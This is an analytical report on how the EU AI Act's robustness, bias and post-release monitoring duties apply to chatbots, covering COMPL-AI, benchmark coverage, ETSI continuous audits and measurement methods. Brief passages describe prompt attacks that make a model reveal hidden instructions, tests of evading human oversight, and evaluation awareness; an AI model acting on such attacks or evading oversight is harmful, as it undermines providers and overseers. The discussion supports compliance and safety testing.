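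Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty of robustness. Article 55 requires a developer to test whether an attacker can get the model to break its safety rules, but it does not expressly require a test of whether a spelling mistake changes the answer. A developer can therefore meet both articles without producing the robustness results that a chatbot's provider needs. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the political negotiations, since the first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models.

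### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published the final version of its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. According to Bristows' *EU AI Act* (2025), the code has three chapters, and developers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

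The Code treats evaluation as part of a continuous cycle in which the developer identifies systemic risks, assesses and reduces them, monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer has to consider: 13 capabilities (what the model can do), such as finding security holes; nine propensities (what it tends to do); and how the model's interface and setting could make harm more likely.

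Two of the nine propensities are "discriminatory bias" and "lack of performance reliability". Prandi and colleagues describe the second as inconsistent or unpredictable behaviour across similar inputs, which is close to what Article 15 means by poor robustness. The Code therefore covers discrimination and everyday unreliability, but only as possible sources of a systemic risk. The four main risks it names are harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model that gives women slightly more cautious advice about loans shows discriminatory bias, but this bias is hard to place under any of the four.

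Parts of the Code concern the developer's organisation rather than the model's behaviour. Commitment 8, for instance, requires the developer to decide who oversees and owns systemic risks, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about this commitment. Such rules can make evaluations more careful, but they don't give a chatbot's provider a figure to use.

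Signing the Code also brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's research service points out that only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the two as comparable tools. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### The AI Office since August 2026

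For the first year, developers had to comply with these duties, but the AI Office could not enforce them. Instead, it held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues about how developers assess and reduce systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documentation, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

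The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Those incidents concerned a developer's control over its agents. It is unclear whether the August requests cover discrimination or unreliable answers.

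The AI Office is unlikely to test many models for these faults soon. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Developers also generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

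### COMPL-AI

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) made the first broad attempt to turn the Act into tests for language models. They began with the six ethical principles in Recital 27 and collected the legal requirements that belong to each, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They translated these requirements into measurable properties and chose published benchmarks for them. To keep the work feasible, they tested each model without the rest of a product.

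They ran the tests on 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama, and converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1. Four of their requirements matter most here.

| Requirement | Main legal basis | What the tests measure | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | Articles 15 and 55 | Whether answers survive misspellings, dialect and paraphrase; whether the model contradicts itself | 0.53–0.90 |
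| Resilience to cyberattacks | Articles 15 and 55 | Whether hostile prompts can override or extract instructions | 0.27–0.80 |
| Absence of bias | Articles 10 and 15, Annex XI | Whether the model favours stereotypes or describes groups differently | 0.65–0.86 |
| Absence of discrimination | Article 10, Annex IV | Whether its estimate of a person's income depends on sex; whether its recommendations depend on protected characteristics | 0.37–0.63 |

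These models are now outdated, so the pattern is more informative than the scores. Smaller models were clearly less robust, but the more capable models were not less discriminatory. GPT-4 Turbo had the best robustness score but only 0.50 on discrimination, where the much weaker Llama 2-70B had the best score, 0.63. A chatbot's provider therefore can't assume that a capable model treats people equally.

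Guldimann and colleagues derive the robustness tests partly from Article 55, because it requires adversarial testing. This part of the mapping is debatable. The Act treats deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity rather than robustness, so Nolte and colleagues' reading fits the text better. On that reading, the misspelling test has a basis in Article 15 but not in the rules for models.

The overall score is also hard to interpret legally. Guldimann and colleagues average the results, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.84 overall despite scoring 0.50 on discrimination. Under the Act, a high score on one requirement does not make up for a breach of another. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use any score to determine whether a model complies until standards define compliance. They nevertheless conclude that none of the models fully complied, mainly because the developers had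 published too little about their training. They reached this conclusion in 2024, before the Act's duties for models applied.

Even people who share the same results might disagree about compliance. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) had three legal experts rate each of 120 invented excerpts of technical documentation for compliance with one of five articles. The experts disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15, the two relevant here.

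Guldimann and colleagues' experience supports leaving these tests to the developer. They wrote a test that measures how toxic the training data is and how negative the words around terms for sensitive groups are. They could not run it for any of the 12 models because they had no access to the data. A chatbot's provider would usually lack access too.

The later version of *COMPL-AI*, the suite from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. This version replaces some of the older benchmarks with harder ones but keeps the same two for discrimination. It now lists 27 benchmarks, nine of them on general capabilities. In March 2026, support for the Code's safety and security chapter was planned but not yet available.

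Scores from the two versions of the suite are not comparable, even on the same benchmark, partly because the new version scores the model's full written answer to some multiple-choice questions, whereas the old one used the probabilities the model assigned to the options. If developers are to test each model once on behalf of everyone, they would first have to agree on such details so that providers could compare models.

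A model's test results may not apply to a modified version either. Companies often use a distilled model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, because it is cheaper to run. INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, worked with LatticeFlow to examine distilled versions of DeepSeek's models and reported significant compliance gaps. A provider that uses a distilled version would need results for that version, not the original.

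### Which risks common benchmarks cover

Prandi and colleagues asked whether the benchmarks that developers already report would satisfy the Code. They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, chose five widely used benchmarks, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to sort each question by the capabilities and propensities it tests. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed closely with those of human experts.

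| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
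| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues then added up the counts for each of the four systemic risks. Harmful manipulation accounts for 88.2% of the questions, CBRN risks for 1.7%, cyber offence for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%. The manipulation figure is probably too high, because one question can count under several headings. It also depends on their own decision to treat hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, since the Code doesn't link propensities to particular risks. They did not list unreliability as a key component of any of the four risks.

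For the Code, the zeros are the main concern, although developers also run specialised tests that this study left out. For a hiring or credit chatbot, the top of the table is less encouraging than it looks, because a single benchmark, BBQ, accounts for 96.4% of the bias questions. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. It covers nine characteristics but not their combinations. Of the five companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported results on it.

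The 36,258 questions on reliability are even less useful for Article 15. Most are counted as reliability questions because they show whether performance varies between subjects or drops on hard problems. None of the six benchmarks systematically tests whether a small change in wording alters the answer, or whether the model gives the same answer on another day. COMPL-AI includes a test with misspelt and paraphrased questions, so developers could close the first of these gaps fairly easily.

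### Why Article 15 concerns the whole chatbot

Better benchmarks would not resolve the legal objection that Article 15 applies to the whole system rather than to the model alone. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must assess each component individually and then derive the system's overall performance from the results.

Their strongest textual evidence is paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, which lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model itself as separate targets for security measures. For robustness they rely on paragraph 4, which permits backup plans and so implies that one part of a system may compensate for another's failure. The requirement to assess every part separately is therefore less explicit for robustness, but in both paragraphs the duty applies to the system.

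In an invented example, a bank builds a chatbot that asks loan applicants about their finances and assesses their creditworthiness. The bank tests the chatbot on 1,000 messages with spelling mistakes and requires it to record the applicant's income correctly for at least 90% of them. It tries a strong model and a weak one, each with two possible additions.

| Set-up | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
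| Model alone | 96% | 85% |
| With a filter that wrongly blocks 12% of misspelt messages | 84% | 75% |
| With an instruction to repeat the income and ask the applicant to confirm it | 99% | 97% |

The filter is meant to stop messages that have nothing to do with loans, but its developer trained it on correctly spelt text. It blocks 12% of the messages whether or not the model would have understood them, so the strong model's pass rate falls from 96% to 84% and it no longer passes. The instruction makes the chatbot read applicants' income back to them. If they correct four out of five mistakes, the weak model's error rate falls from 15% to 3%, and it passes where it failed alone.

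The filter can also introduce discrimination that no test of the model would reveal. Suppose such spelling mistakes appear in 10% of the messages from ethnic group A and 40% of those from group B, because more of group B's members write in a second language. The filter then wrongly blocks 1.2% of group A's messages and 4.8% of group B's, even if the model treats both groups identically.

Assessing each component separately would probably not be enough either. The filter might do well on its own test if that test contained only correctly spelt messages. The bank discovers the problem when it sends misspelt messages through the finished chatbot, so a test of the whole system has to supplement Nolte and colleagues' assessment of its components.

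### How model results can reduce the provider's work

Defenders of model testing can accept all of this and still argue that the developer's results reduce what the provider has to test. Suppose the bank's chatbot will serve customers in five languages, and the bank wants to test six kinds of disturbance in each, such as spelling mistakes and paraphrases. With 400 prompts for each of the 30 combinations, the bank needs 12,000 prompts.

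If the developer's results show that the model is stable in 24 of the 30 combinations, the bank can run the full test on the other six and a short test of 50 prompts on each of the 24. It then needs 3,600 prompts, 70% fewer than if it ran the full test on all 30. The short tests are meant to catch faults that the bank itself has added. If a filter blocks 12% of misspelt messages, a test with 50 such messages would almost certainly reveal it. A fault that affects 1% of messages would show up only about 40% of the time, so the bank should test more thoroughly wherever a rare error could do serious harm.

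Testing the underlying model also helps to find the cause of a chatbot's failure. If the finished chatbot misreads incomes written in Polish and the developer's tests show the model handles misspelt Polish well, the bank should look first at its own filter, instructions and documents. If the model did badly in those tests, the bank can choose another model before it builds anything.

A provider can rely on the developer's tests only if the developer has tested something similar to the provider's use and discloses enough detail for the provider to judge the similarity. A model's good score on misspelt exam questions is weak evidence of how well it will handle misspelt incomes. The bank must also run the version the developer tested, with comparable settings.

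Within those limits, sharing results would take less work than having every provider start from scratch, but developers have little legal reason to produce the results that providers need. Article 55 does not require robustness tests, and the Code treats bias mainly as a source of systemic risk. For now, a chatbot's provider would have to obtain such tests by contract, which is easier for a large bank than for a small recruitment firm. The Commission could help both by including robustness and bias in its first request for standards on general-purpose models.

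## The case for continuous assessment instead of a single approval

Test results hold only for the version tested, whether a developer tested the model or a provider tested the finished chatbot. Suppose a hiring chatbot interviews applicants and ranks them using a retrieval corpus of job descriptions and scoring guides. If its provider rebuilds the corpus every week, edits the instructions every month and adopts a new model every quarter, it makes 68 changes a year, and the version that passed its test on 1 January is no longer in use by February.

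On this view, the provider should keep testing the chatbot for as long as people use it. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from one of the three European standards organisations, sets out a method for doing this. ETSI accepts that a "snapshot" of compliance may be enough for products that change slowly, but considers it inadequate for machine learning. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* makes the same criticism of one-off certificates.

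### What the Act requires after release

The Act already gives providers duties that continue after release. Article 9 requires risk management to be a continuous, iterative process throughout the system's life. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, partly so that the provider can recognise dangerous situations and substantial modifications. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider systematically collects and analyses data on the system's performance in use and checks whether it still complies.

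The provider has to repeat the conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, traces the idea to EU product-safety law. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. The test in the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

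The word "affects" is ambiguous. Read literally, it would cover an update that makes a chatbot more robust. The Blue Guide's focus on increased risk suggests a narrower reading. That reading is also more sensible, because the literal one would give providers a reason to leave known faults unfixed.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Most chatbots do not learn in this sense, because the language model stays the same until somebody replaces or retrains it. But Article 3(23) excludes foreseen and planned changes from the definition of substantial modification for every kind of system, so an ordinary chatbot's provider can also plan changes in advance.

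It is unclear how detailed the plan must be. A sentence such as "we may update the model" would cover almost any change, but the provider would not have assessed those changes. Schnurr writes that learning systems must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, which makes sense for chatbots too. For example, the hiring chatbot's provider could plan to adopt later versions of its model if no more than 2% of test applicants move on or off the shortlist. Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but leaves fewer changes to reassess later.

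### Four changes to a hiring chatbot

A new model version may well be a substantial modification if the provider has not planned for it. Schnurr describes a vendor that replaces the language model in a hiring system with a newer one, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. In his view, whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such updates. This is a problem for a provider whose supplier changes a model without changing its name. The provider has done nothing, but Article 3(23) refers to a change to the system without specifying who makes it. The provider should therefore insist on a fixed model version, or at least advance notice of changes.

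Correcting a typing error in a chatbot's instructions will rarely matter, but adding a few words that tell it to prefer applicants who write like native speakers could disadvantage some ethnic groups and create a risk that the provider never assessed. An instruction can also change the chatbot's purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer reconfigures a recruitment system to evaluate its own employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos. He considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. He leaves open whether the same applies when an employer only adjusts the scoring weights on a settings page supplied by the vendor. The vendor can foresee every setting it offers, so it should test the extreme ones before release.

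Whether rebuilding the retrieval corpus counts as a substantial modification is more contentious. Paul and Nandy argue that it does not, because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. But Article 3(23) does not mention weights, and the AI system includes the documents it searches. A provider can easily foresee a weekly rebuild, but it is much less likely to have foreseen a rise in false answers like the advisory chatbot's, from 3.2% to 7.1%. In a high-risk system, routine rebuilds that cause such a rise could be a substantial modification.

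Several small rebuilds can also add up to a large change, so the provider should compare each new version with the version assessed for conformity. It should keep its original robustness baseline for the same reason.

A new tool is the clearest of the four cases. If the chatbot can search the web for applicants' names, it may find their age, religion or photographs. If it can send rejection letters, it may send them before a recruiter has checked the ranking. Schnurr lists external tools and greater autonomy among the changes that can affect compliance. The provider could avoid a new assessment by assessing the tool before release, as part of the first one.

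In most of these cases, the provider can only know whether a change affects compliance, and so whether it must reassess, by testing the changed chatbot. This is a good argument for routine testing. If a new assessment is needed, the Blue Guide lets the provider reuse tests and documents on aspects that the change does not affect.

In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that these list examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Lists would be less useful where several systems interact. He describes a hospital where one system's patient risk scores feed into two others. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the other two systems were built for the old scores and may now perform worse. None of the three has undergone a substantial modification,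 yet patients may be at greater risk. The same could happen to a hiring chatbot that takes scores from another company's CV-screening tool.

### ETSI's continuous audit

ETSI illustrates its six-step method with an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets and drafts replies. The risk in this example is that the assistant reveals names, email addresses or telephone numbers.

| Step | What happens | Support-ticket example |
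|---|---|---|
| A0: Scoping | The provider collects the requirements that apply | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| A1: Operationalisation | The provider turns them into risks, metrics, thresholds and measurements | Leaks in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries |
| A2: Evidence gathering | Software takes the measurements | Scans every week and whenever the provider deploys a new version |
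| A3: Analysis | Software compares the results with the thresholds | 0.3%, a pass |
| A4: Reporting | The system receives a conformity status | "Conformant" |
| A5: Follow-up | The provider corrects faults, and the next cycle checks the repair | Nothing to correct |

A new assessment cycle can begin on a schedule, after an update, or when the software detects drift, worse performance or a security problem. Stakeholders approve the method at the start and again after significant changes, and they review the results more often. The provider can assess itself, involve a third party or seek certification. ETSI describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke automatically as results arrive. The Act lets the hiring chatbot's provider assess itself, so such a certificate would be voluntary.

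The audit can also include suppliers. The chatbot's software could query the model developer's latest test results and combine them with its own, which would warn the provider early if a new model version had failed a test. This works only if the developer runs suitable tests and agrees to share the results.

ETSI acknowledges that the Act does not require its method, and following the method creates no presumption of conformity. Providers who use it also set their own thresholds. In the support-ticket example, the engineering team decided that a leak rate below 0.5% was acceptable.

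Paul and Nandy point out that ETSI defines no triggers specific to language models, and they propose five:

- a shift in the chatbot's outputs, measured over 24 hours
- a change to the retrieval corpus
- a change to the instructions
- a change to an adapter, a small add-on that fine-tunes the model
- a new ability, which the provider looks for every month

The least serious signals trigger an automatic robustness test within four hours. More serious ones also require a human risk review within 48 hours, and a new ability leads to a full reassessment. The list of signals does not include a new base model or a new tool, although either might be detected as a shift in outputs. The corpus check compares document fingerprints, so it responds the same way to a corrected comma as to a new scoring guide. The provider can use it to decide when to run a test, but not to judge whether the change matters.

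### Assurance cases

An assurance case is meant to explain why the chosen tests are the right ones, which even a long series of passed tests does not show. It is a structured argument that divides a general claim into narrower ones, links each to evidence, and records assumptions and possible objections.

*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) outlines such a case for the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5). Its example is an attack in which certain characters in a prompt make a language model swear or reveal its hidden instructions. The provider could first filter out prompts containing those characters. It could then refine the filter by testing which combinations affect its model, or retrain the model at greater cost. A machine-readable map connects the attacks, the defences and the legal duty, and a factsheet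 presents the argument to human readers.

The same structure could help the hiring chatbot's provider after a change. Suppose the provider claims that spelling mistakes rarely affect an applicant's rank, based on a test of version 3 of the model. When it adopts version 4, the assurance case shows that this claim needs new evidence, while a claim about how applicants can reach a human recruiter may still stand. The provider could then repeat only the tests affected by the change, as the Blue Guide allows.

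A chatbot's parts influence one another, however, so assuming that a change leaves a claim untouched is risky. A longer scoring guide in the corpus might cause the model to overlook an instruction it used to follow. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues also concede that people have to construct the arguments by hand, which makes the method less useful for tracking changes. They had not yet tested it experimentally, so there is little evidence that it would work for a product that changes every week.

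### Regulatory sandboxes

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supervised trial in a regulatory sandbox could work for a small company with a recruitment system. The company applies, and the authority helps it interpret the Act. The company translates the requirements into design choices and tests, the authority gives feedback, and they repeat this until they agree on, for example, what counts as sufficient robustness. They then write a joint exit report that other companies and authorities can learn from.

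Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because fixing rules too early would prevent people from learning what works. That uncertainty is easier to accept in a supervised trial than in a chatbot already used to decide who gets an interview. They also discuss the Sandbox Configurator, proposed software in which lawyers, engineers and authorities would record requirements and test goals in a shared machine-readable format. Everyone could see what had changed between rounds, and smaller changes each round would suggest that they were nearing agreement.

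A sandbox cannot monitor a product for years, so it cannot replace continuous assessment. It could help the provider and the authority agree on a plan for later changes, including how much the rankings may shift before a new assessment is necessary. For now, few providers are likely to benefit. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite other researchers who find the technical infrastructure underdeveloped and see too few incentives for companies to take part.

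### What the draft standards add

Two of the draft European standards cover the period after release. Both went to public enquiry in May 2026 and may still change. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, supports Article 9. It requires the provider to collect information before and after release, review it and decide what action to take. The provider must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. A provider that followed it would have a procedure for dealing with a rise in wrong answers, but would still have to decide how large a rise to accept.

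The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, is more useful for detecting changes. It has a section on events that indicate a potential substantial modification. The logs must also make it possible to determine whether the system conformed to the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose. For a chatbot, this would presumably mean recording which model version, instructions and documents produced each answer. If a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and traced to its cause. A rejected applicant who complained months later would then have a better chance of finding out what happened.

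### Late detection and unreliable monitors

Logs and monitoring often reveal a fault only after it has harmed somebody. Suppose the hiring chatbot interviews 3,000 applicants a week, and a new model version wrongly keeps 2% of them off the shortlist. If the provider tests once a week, up to 60 people could lose their chance of a job before it notices the fault. Fixing the chatbot would not help them if the employer had already hired somebody else.

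ETSI's second example shows a similar delay. A system that forecasts demand for an online shop fails its test on 7 August and receives the status "non-conformant (temporary)", with a correction due by 15 August. Poor forecasts during those eight days may lose the shop some sales, but letting the hiring chatbot conduct unfair interviews for that long would be much harder to defend. If a high-risk system does not comply, Article 20 requires its provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, as appropriate. The hiring chatbot's provider should therefore be able to return to an earlier version at once.

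The provider can prevent much of this harm by testing its own changes before applicants encounter them. Such testing cannot prevent harm that arises when the applicant pool changes, for example because an employer starts recruiting in another country. Continuous assessment therefore works better as an addition to pre-release testing than as a replacement for it.

Automated monitors also make mistakes. In the support-ticket example, the scanner found personal data in 0.3% of outputs and log entries. If it misses half of all leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, and the assistant should have failed. The scanner relies partly on a machine-learning model that looks for names. ETSI requires providers to assess the uncertainty of AI-based testing tools, but its example doesn't include this assessment.

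Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a provider runs 20 independent checks each week, and each has a 5% chance of failing a sound chatbot, at least one will fail in 64% of weeks. Staff may then begin to ignore the alarms. The provider could reduce false alarms by setting stricter criteria for raising one, but it would then miss more real faults.

Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, while the testing tools and metrics are still under development. For chatbots, this is a serious objection to ETSI's approach, because a provider that repeats a poor robustness test every week will collect more results without learning much more about whether the chatbot is robust.

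### The burden on small providers

Before using ETSI's method, a provider needs people who understand both AI and auditing, infrastructure for continuous monitoring, an AI training programme for the staff involved, and a named person responsible for each system's risks. A large bank probably has much of this already, but a ten-person recruitment start-up does not.

Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so a small provider does not have to build everything that ETSI describes. It could freeze the model version and instructions, group changes into four releases a year, and run the same full test before each one. The corpus is harder to freeze because job vacancies change every week, but a short test after each rebuild would catch large errors. The provider would release improvements later than a competitor that updates constantly, but that delay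 seems reasonable for a product that affects people's careers.

### Conventional systems also drift

The demand forecaster in ETSI's example contains no language model, yet it became less reliable because customers changed their behaviour. The test compared live data with the training data using the population stability index. To calculate it, the provider divides the data into ranges and finds each range's share of the old and new data. For each range, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum of the results. If half of the training data lay below a certain value and three quarters of the live data now do, the index is 0.25 × ln(0.75/0.5) + (−0.25) × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.27. The forecaster's index was also about 0.27, above the example's limit of 0.20.

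A bank could run the same test on its borrowers' incomes. It may also retrain its credit-scoring model every few months, which raises the same legal question as a new version of a chatbot's model. A single approval is therefore inadequate for many conventional systems too.

Much of the difference between a chatbot and a credit-scoring system is one of degree. A chatbot has more parts that can change, they often change more frequently, and several companies may control them. A provider can remove much of this difference by keeping the model, instructions and documents unchanged. A bank that retrained its credit-scoring model every night would also have many of the chatbot provider's problems.

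The bank and the hiring chatbot's provider also differ in how they can test a new version, and this difference is harder to remove. The bank can run the new score on 2,000 stored applications and see which decisions change. The provider cannot reuse old interviews in the same way, because the new version may ask a different second question, which the applicant's stored answer will not fit. It needs people or software to play the applicants, and must then judge whether two different conversations gave an applicant the same chance.

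## Can the robustness of open-ended answers be measured?

The bank tested its credit score by comparing accuracy on clean and disturbed applications, which Nolte and colleagues describe as the usual method in machine learning. This method needs a right answer for every case, but a hiring chatbot can ask many good follow-up questions. Its provider therefore first has to decide what should stay the same when an applicant misspells a word.

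### What takes the place of accuracy

The provider can often score a specific item within a free-text answer. A credit chatbot has to record the applicant's income, and a program can check that figure however the chatbot words its reply. Similarly, a hiring chatbot produces a score or a place on the shortlist. If an answer contains no such item, the provider can write a list of requirements, for example that the answer gives the application deadline and promises nothing about the result. The provider can then measure robustness by the share of answers that meet all the requirements under disturbance, instead of by accuracy.

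The provider can also check whether the answers to a clean and a disturbed version of a question would lead a reader to do the same thing. This shows whether the chatbot is consistent but not whether it is right, since it could give every applicant the same wrong deadline. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports, from studies in fields such as medicine and software engineering, that consistency and correctness are only weakly correlated.

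The result can depend on which score is used, as it did for the bank, where the net loss of accuracy was small but a larger number of decisions changed. Nolte and colleagues call choosing a flattering measure "robustness hacking" and leave it to future research.

The answers also have to be scored. This can be done by a program that looks for an exact match, by human raters, or by a judging model, which is a language model that marks another model's answers.

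| Test | What stays the same | What the tester scores | Usual scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording and misspelling | The meaning and the right answer | Loss of correct answers | Exact match |
| Change of language | The content of the request | Difference in correct answers or refusals | Judging model, checked by native speakers |
| Repetition | The prompt and, as far as possible, the settings | How often the decision changes | Exact match or judging model |
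| Long conversation | The facts the user supplies in total | The final answer, and the gap between best and worst runs | Exact match or judging model |
| Misleading document | The question and the rest of the corpus | Whether the answer repeats the false content | Exact match on the planted fact |
| Attack suite | The list of attacks | Share of attacks that succeed | Exact match for leaked text, people or a judging model for prohibited advice |

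### Rewording and misspelling

The most thorough recent evidence on the effects of wording comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta. The team altered questions from eight public benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, without changing the right answers. They added typing errors, merged and split words, put stray characters around the prompt, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and had a language model paraphrase the questions. A judging model checked samples of every type of alteration, and three experts also labelled samples of the types most likely to change the meaning. The altered question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged.

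The table gives the loss of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, in percentage points, for the most harmful alteration of each type.

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to words, such as typing errors | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Stray characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas or emotional phrases | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made its results worse, and both companies have since released stronger models. The effect of alterations on model rankings may last longer than the scores. A single type of alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases, so a provider that picks the top model on a benchmark with unaltered text may not get the best one for customers who type badly.

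Romanou and colleagues also separate hard questions from fragile ones, which the model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. For each question, let *p* be the share of its wordings that the model answers correctly. The total variance of the results is the variance of *p* between questions plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Only fragile questions add to the second term, and the brittleness score is that term's share of the total variance.

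If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in every wording, 10 in none and 10 in half of the wordings, its accuracy is 85% and the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275. The 10 questions whose results change with the wording contribute 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, so the brittleness score, which is their share of the total variance, is about 20%. Another model with 85% accuracy could score zero if it always failed the same 15 questions. Its provider could warn users about those 15 subjects, which is much harder when failure depends on a typing error. For some of the models tested, changes of wording accounted for up to half of the variance.

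Most of these questions required only a letter answer, so the figures don't apply directly to a chatbot's advice. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark that does cover open-ended instructions. It compares several equivalent wordings of each instruction. Even strong models did substantially worse on the worst wording, and it was often impossible to predict which wording that would be. A provider should therefore report the result for the worst wording along with the average.

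The source of the rewordings also matters. Romanou and colleagues suspect that paraphrases did little harm partly because a language model wrote them in tidy, standard prose. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) instead uses controlled synonym swaps and grammatical changes, which preserve meaning more strictly. Neither method is likely to produce the kind of message a tired applicant types on a phone, so the hiring chatbot's provider should also collect real messages.

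### Changing the language

A provider can test robustness across languages by translating a set of requests and comparing the answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. A judging model classified each answer as a refusal or not, without being told which model had written it.

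To check the judging model, a native speaker of each Indian language reviewed 320 of its labels. Garg and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four of the requests caused 46 of the 68 disagreements. The true agreement may be lower, because the reviewers could see the label they were checking.

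A worse result in one language can therefore be due to the chatbot, the translation or the judge. A bank that tests its chatbot in Polish and Portuguese needs speakers of each language to check a sample of the questions and the judge's scores before it attributes the result to the chatbot.

### Asking the same question again

Setting a chatbot's temperature to zero reduces the variation between its answers but does not reliably remove it. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites experiments in which hosted models' answers varied even under settings that should have made them deterministic.

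*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random choices). For 32% of the requests, the model switched at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying. With a different judging model the figure was 27.3%, so the result depended partly on which model classified the answers.

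Repeating a prompt only a few times can easily miss an occasional failure. If a chatbot fails a certain prompt one time in ten, the probability that it passes 20 independent repeats is 0.9^20, or 12%. The provider would need 29 repeats to bring that probability below 5%.

Repeating the same prompt also provides a baseline that the other tests need. Suppose misspelling an applicant's answers changes the shortlist decision in 8% of cases, but sending the correctly spelt answers twice changes it in 6%. Most of the 8% is then the chatbot's ordinary variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and acknowledge that their brittleness scores include some of this variation.

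### Long conversations

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task. The models received complete instructions at once in one version, and in the other a simulated user made an incomplete request and added the details over several messages. Performance was on average 39% lower in the longer conversations. The models often guessed missing details early, tried to give a final answer too soon, and then relied on it.

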